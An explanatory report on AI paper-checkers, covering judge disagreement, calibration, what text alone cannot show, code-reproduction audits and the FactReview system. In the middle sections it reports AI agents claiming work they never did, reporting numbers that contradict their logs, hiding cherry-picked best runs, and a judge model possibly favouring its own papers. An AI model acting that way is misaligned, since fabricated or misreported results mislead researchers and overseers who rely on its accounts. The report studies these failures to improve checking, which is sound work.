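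Two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges. A checker got credit for a paper only if both judges agreed that one of its reports described exactly the problem in the authors' note. To estimate precision, the judges read the PDF and assessed each report, including reports of problems that weren't in the note. A report counted as correct only if both judges agreed that the problem was real.

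| Checker | Reports per paper (PDF) | Known error found, PDF | Known error found, LaTeX | Precision, PDF | Cost per paper, PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8 | 48.2% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 6.4 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 39.2% | 36.3% | 35.2% | 15.7 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 38.4% | 34.7% | 23.3% | 3.3 cents |
| o4-mini | 4.7 | 38.0% | 38.8% | 26.7% | 3.8 cents |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 11.0% | 24.1% | 36.4% | 15.9 cents |

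o3 found the most known errors, at less than half the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision but reported no problem at all in 64.9% of the PDFs, or about 159 papers whose own authors had withdrawn them over a critical error. It did better with LaTeX, so part of its difficulty may have been with reading PDFs.

The scores also depended heavily on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, o3 would have been credited with finding 80.4% of the known errors instead of 48.2%. With o3 itself as the only judge, the figure would have been 50.2%. When the authors' note about an error was vague, Gemini tended to fill in the missing details. In one case, a checker had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, and the note mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini called it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

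Precision also varied widely, depending on how correct reports were counted. o3 made about 1,180 reports on the 245 papers. Its precision would be about 10% if only matches with the authors' notes counted, at one per paper. When the reports were judged by models instead, o3 alone accepted 37% of them, Gemini alone accepted 55%, and the two together accepted 30%.

As a judge, o3 therefore rejected most of the reports it had made as a checker. The instruction for judges may have encouraged this by asking them to be careful not to get the authors into trouble by mistake. Asking a model to check its own reports could be a cheap way to remove false alarms, but the experiment doesn't show whether o3 rejected the right ones, because no human expert reviewed the reports. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott connect this to an older problem in economics, that anyone who delegates checking to a monitor must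 then find a way to assess the monitor.

The authors' withdrawal notes are also an imperfect answer key. Even after the filtering, some described the problem only as "a crucial error in Lemma 2", so a checker that misunderstood Lemma 2 could match the note by luck. An author may also have given the wrong reason for withdrawing. And authors withdraw papers only over errors they have noticed and are willing to admit, which may not be typical of the errors that remain in the literature.

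The most important gap for the editor is that the test contained no sound papers, so its results can fill in only the first row of the table. o3 used all five of its allowed reports on most of the withdrawn papers. If it does the same with sound papers, it will flag nearly everything, and a flagged paper will be no more likely to be flawed than one picked at random.

Zhang and Abernethy advised developers to check models' reviews carefully for false alarms before posting them online. The astrophysics audit is an example of what can happen otherwise.

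### What calibration has to achieve

The editor could save more time if the checker attached a reliable confidence score to each flag. Suppose it sorts its 279 flags into two groups:

| Stated confidence | Flags | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 5% | 179 | 9 | 170 |

These scores are well calibrated, and they are useful because they separate good flags from bad ones. A checker that gave all 279 flags a confidence of 35% would be equally well calibrated, but the editor could not use the scores to decide which flags to check first.

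Whether the editor can skip the second group depends on how long a flag takes to examine and how much work a missed error wastes. Suppose examining a flag takes two hours and a missed error wastes 100 hours of other people's work. Examining a flag is then worthwhile if its chance of being right is above 2 ÷ 100 = 2%, so the editor should read even the flags at 5%. If a missed error wastes only 20 hours, the threshold is 10% and the editor can skip them. The checker's scores have to be accurate near the threshold, where an error of a few percentage points changes the decision. The scores in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test were too unreliable for this.

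Trusting a clean report requires different evidence. In the editor's example, only 1 of the 721 papers without a flag is flawed, or 0.14%, but this assumes that the checker catches 99% of every kind of invalidating error. If 20 of the 100 flawed papers have errors of a kind it never recognizes, about 21 flawed papers get a clean report, and the rate rises to 2.8%. A test with a fixed list of error types can't show how often the checker misses errors of other types.

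The editor could have specialists examine a sample of the papers that the checker passed, to measure directly how many contain an invalidating error. The specialists would have to check about 300 papers and find no such error for the editor to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed papers have one. That is a lot of work, but a group of journals could share it.

The results would apply only to similar papers. If a flag has a 35% chance of being right when 10% of papers are flawed, and the checker correctly reports that as its confidence, the same flag has only a 7% chance of being right when 1.5% of papers are flawed. Someone who moves a checker to another field, or uses it after authors have started checking their own drafts, has to recalibrate it.

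Some developers now measure false alarms on sound papers. *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a website of biology and medicine paper reviews by Gemini 4 Argon, scores papers out of 10. In a calibration test with 200 papers, no sound paper scored below 5. If half of those papers were sound, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, or 27 false flags among the editor's 900 sound papers.

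The site also reports how well repeated reviews of the same paper agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For papers from the ordinary literature, agreement was 0.86 for single reviews and 0.95 for averages of three. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that appears in every review.

Some of these misunderstandings happen because the model reads only the main text. If the authors describe a control experiment in a supplementary file, every review may list it as missing. People can submit the missing context on the site and request a new decision, and the authors usually know best where to find it.

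## What the text of a paper cannot show

A checker that reads a manuscript has only the authors' word for what they did and measured. Authors can upload a missing supplementary file, but the file can't prove that they ran the control experiment it describes.

### Why the verdict is conditional

Suppose two teams write up the drug trial in exactly the same words. Both report that they followed all 200 patients, and that 60 of 100 improved on the drug and 40 of 100 on the placebo. One team's report is true, but the other team lost track of 50 patients and made up their results. Even a very capable checker has no basis for giving the two papers different verdicts, because it receives the same text in both cases. Better recall doesn't help, because the second manuscript contains no error to find.

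Someone who reads only the text can therefore establish at most that the conclusion follows if the authors did what they describe and got the results they report. The reader takes the reported methods and data as premises, like axioms added to a Lean proof. Of the four questions about a conclusion, the reader can then answer whether it follows, but not whether it is true.

If a conclusion doesn't follow even when the reader accepts every reported number, the paper fails to support it whether or not the numbers are real. Readers can also judge most mathematical proofs from the text alone, because the proof itself is on the page, whereas an experimental paper contains only a report of the evidence.

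### Traces in the text

Real manuscripts are rarely as flawless as the second team's, and what authors leave out or change may show:

| What stays hidden | Trace it may leave in the text | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Work that nobody did | An experiment in the methods has no results, or the stated hardware could not have run it in the stated time | Dated logs and output files |
| Altered or invented data | Impossible averages, or P values that don't match the test statistics | Original measurements |
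| Selected results | An outcome in the methods never appears in the results, or the measure changes between tables | All runs, and a plan written beforehand |
| Code that differs from its description | A model size or running time that doesn't fit the described method | The code and the released model |

Simple programs already look for some of these traces. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. The GRIM test looks for averages that are impossible for the given number of participants. If 20 patients each answer with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. The other, statcheck, recalculates P values from the printed test statistics. Its developers applied it to some 250,000 P values and found at least one mismatch in about half of the papers. But someone who invents complete patient records and calculates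 the averages from them will pass both tests.

A paper's text may not show that its results were selected. Suppose a new training method makes no difference, and repeated runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the true average. If a paper reports only that run, the result is real, but the method will appear to have improved performance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), in which AI agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without that selection.

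### Papers whose complete record is public

An AI *agent* is a language model that can run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. Its files and logs stay on the computer, so researchers can compare a paper it writes with what it did. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 existing papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, submitting a paper, code and logs for each one.

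None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission by answering a list of questions, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace to entries in the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. It judged each submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four judgments passed it. A submission that failed any item failed the check.

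In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code or the required procedure, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Many submissions had more than one of these problems. Only two presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

The judge's explanations, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues analyzed, show how it used the record. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten runs with different random starting points, but the files contained nine. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. Someone with only the manuscript could not have found these discrepancies from those statements, because 400 rounds is as plausible as 320.

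An agent may not notice such a gap either. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but based it on the same incomplete list. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never started four of the planned experiments. Only a comparison with the original plan reveals the missing experiments.

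The 114 failures depend partly on how strict the check was and which model judged the submissions. If a submission could pass with 90% of its items, 104 would still have failed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again with the same questions. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents being judged, and it passed 11 of its own 15 papers, the most of any agent. Bias toward its own papers is probably only part of the reason, because a program that uses no language model could trace 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers to its result files, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% to 17% for the other seven agents.

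People examined 211 numerical results from 18 submissions and found 53 that the files didn't support. Of these, 47 did appear in the files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline's score. A GRIM test can't detect this kind of mistake because the number is a real result.

Even a checker with access to the files can accept numbers that the files don't support. A simple search for the number accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when given the paper's passage and the three best-matching file entries, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The matching program was stricter. People agreed with 92% of its confirmations, but they could also trace more than half of the numbers it failed to confirm, so a failure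 to trace a number is a reason to look further but not evidence that the number is false.

Earlier agents had a similar problem. Lee and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a test in which agents propose their own ideas for machine-learning research and submit full papers. Coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of their tasks. Lee and colleagues point out that a paper with such results can still read as sound.

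These rates apply to papers by AI agents working alone on hard problems. Human authors may do better or worse, but this is harder to check because their records are usually private.

### Rerunning published experiments

Many authors in machine learning publish their code, and a checker can compare it with the paper. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent do this for 100 randomly chosen papers from the NeurIPS conference. It retrieved code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper. Most were missing code or differences between the method described and the method programmed. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the reports and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. The rate of false alarms is much lower than in most tests of checkers that read only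 the text, probably because a reviewer can look up the line of code that a report cites.

Running the code goes a step further. In July 2026, the company SAI published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, about 0.7% of the submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, SAI's system read each paper, downloaded the available code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the results with the paper's claims one at a time.

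According to 程, the system could check at least five claims in 92 of the papers. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers (37%), and more than 80% in only 8 (9%). 机器之心 gives the same 34 and 8, but out of 105 completed reproductions (32% and 8%). The system reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, depending on whether SAI counted papers with at least one, three or five checkable claims.

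One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model does. In the released version, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. Readers could have noticed this from the text only if it had given enough detail to count the parameters. Either figure could apply to the printed results, because the authors may have released a different version from the one they tested. Another paper contained a table on the reliability of a model used as a judge, but the published code included neither that model nor any program that could produce the table.

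### A failed reproduction and a false claim

Most of the reasons 程 lists for the failures don't show that a claim is wrong. Some repositories lacked important files, and others relied on software whose newer versions no longer worked together. Four papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. The claims in these papers are unverified but may well be true.

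Suppose a paper reports 90% accuracy and someone reruns its code. If the program crashes, they learn nothing about the accuracy. If it reaches 80% on a smaller dataset, the change in data may explain the difference. If it reaches 80% with the same data, settings and model, that is evidence against the claim, although a few more runs are needed to see how much the result varies by chance. The 90% could also have come from a lucky run, in which case the paper reported a real result but was wrong about what the method usually achieves.

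Results can also differ because of the person or agent doing the reproduction. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports on a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim appeared false or remained in dispute. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so in those cases someone must have made a mistake, used a different setup or had an unusual run.

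Reproducing a study's results does not show that its data are real. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) use "reproducing" a study to mean getting its results again from the same data. If the second drug-trial team published its spreadsheet and analysis code, anyone could reproduce its percentages exactly, even though the outcomes of the 50 patients were invented. Someone would have to compare the spreadsheet with the patients' medical records to discover this. A new trial could show whether the drug works, but not whether the original team had invented data.

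### FactReview, step by step

One system can do most of these checks. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built one that reads a paper, compares its claims with other publications, and runs the code if there is any. One of their examples is a paper on a program that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions.

A language model first lists every claim that it can check separately and records the passage each comes from. It found 116 such claims in the city paper. The system also looks for language errors, unclear figures, and references to publications that don't exist.

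Four agents then check the claims, each with a different kind of evidence. One searches for earlier work that might undermine a claim of novelty, and checks whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them. Another redoes the derivations. A third compares the described method with the code, and the fourth checks whether a fair experiment supports each experimental conclusion. The city paper credits most of the image quality to one component, but a reader can see in the text that removing it worsened the error score by 4.49 points, while removing another component worsened it by 15.38.

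For claims that need a test, the system writes a plan and runs the authors' code. It may repair software versions, file paths and launch settings in up to three rounds, but it may not change the experiment. A result counts as evidence only if its dataset, measure and model all match those in the claim. Of the seven experiments planned for the city paper, one ran at first and three ran after two rounds of repairs.

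One of these runs tested whether the written instruction controls the scene. The system kept the objects the same and changed only the instruction, from a "university campus" to an "industrial district". Both times, the program passed the same description to the component that draws the scene, so the instruction had no effect at that stage. In another run, the error score was about 390 instead of the reported 369, and the system found no explanation for the gap.

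At the end, each claim receives one of four labels. *Supported* means that the evidence is sufficient, and *Flawed* means that no reasonable explanation could save the claim. *Questioned* means that there is a specific doubt the authors might be able to resolve, and *Unverified* means that there is too little evidence to decide. Both claims from the city paper's test runs were Questioned. A language model judges each piece of evidence, and an ordinary program then assigns the label by fixed rules. When Yue and colleagues had the model apply the same rules instead, it labeled 12.4% of the problematic claims as Supported, compared with 6.8% when the program applied them.

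One evaluation compared FactReview with other systems on 300 papers. In the table, problematic claims are those that human annotators labeled Flawed or Questioned. Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose coding agents, which could also search for evidence and run code.

| | One request to GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Codex | FactReview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic claims labeled Supported | 29.6% | 16.8% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
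| Problematic claims flagged | 43.7% | 68.9% | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| Supported claims labeled Supported | 76.8% | 80.4% | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| All claims given the right label | 56.9% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |

FactReview accepted fewer than half as many problematic claims as Codex, but it also confirmed slightly fewer sound ones. The comparison may somewhat favor FactReview, because the annotators started from claims that part of FactReview had extracted, then corrected them and added missing ones.

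Little of this advantage can come from running code. Only 28 of the 300 papers had a code repository. FactReview got the necessary software and files working for 19 of them, completed at least one experiment for 14, and obtained usable evidence for 8. For the other 292 papers, it had no results of its own to compare with the reported ones, so its positive verdicts on their experiments were still conditional. On the 28 papers with code, turning off code execution raised the share of problematic claims labeled Supported from 6.5% to 8.0%. Turning off the literature search had a larger effect, reducing the share of problematic claims flagged across all 300 papers by 14.6 percentage points.

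The reports did help people find more problems in less time. Ten students with reviewing experience found an average of 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes with a FactReview report, 7.1 in 34 minutes with a Codex report, and 5.6 in 96 minutes on their own.

A FactReview report costs $3.20 on average, or $14.40 if the system completes an experiment. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML papers at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 papers at over $100,000. FactReview is cheaper partly because it has only an hour and one graphics processor per paper. It usually tests a finished model instead of training a new one, so it can show that the released model performs as reported, but not that the described training would reproduce it.
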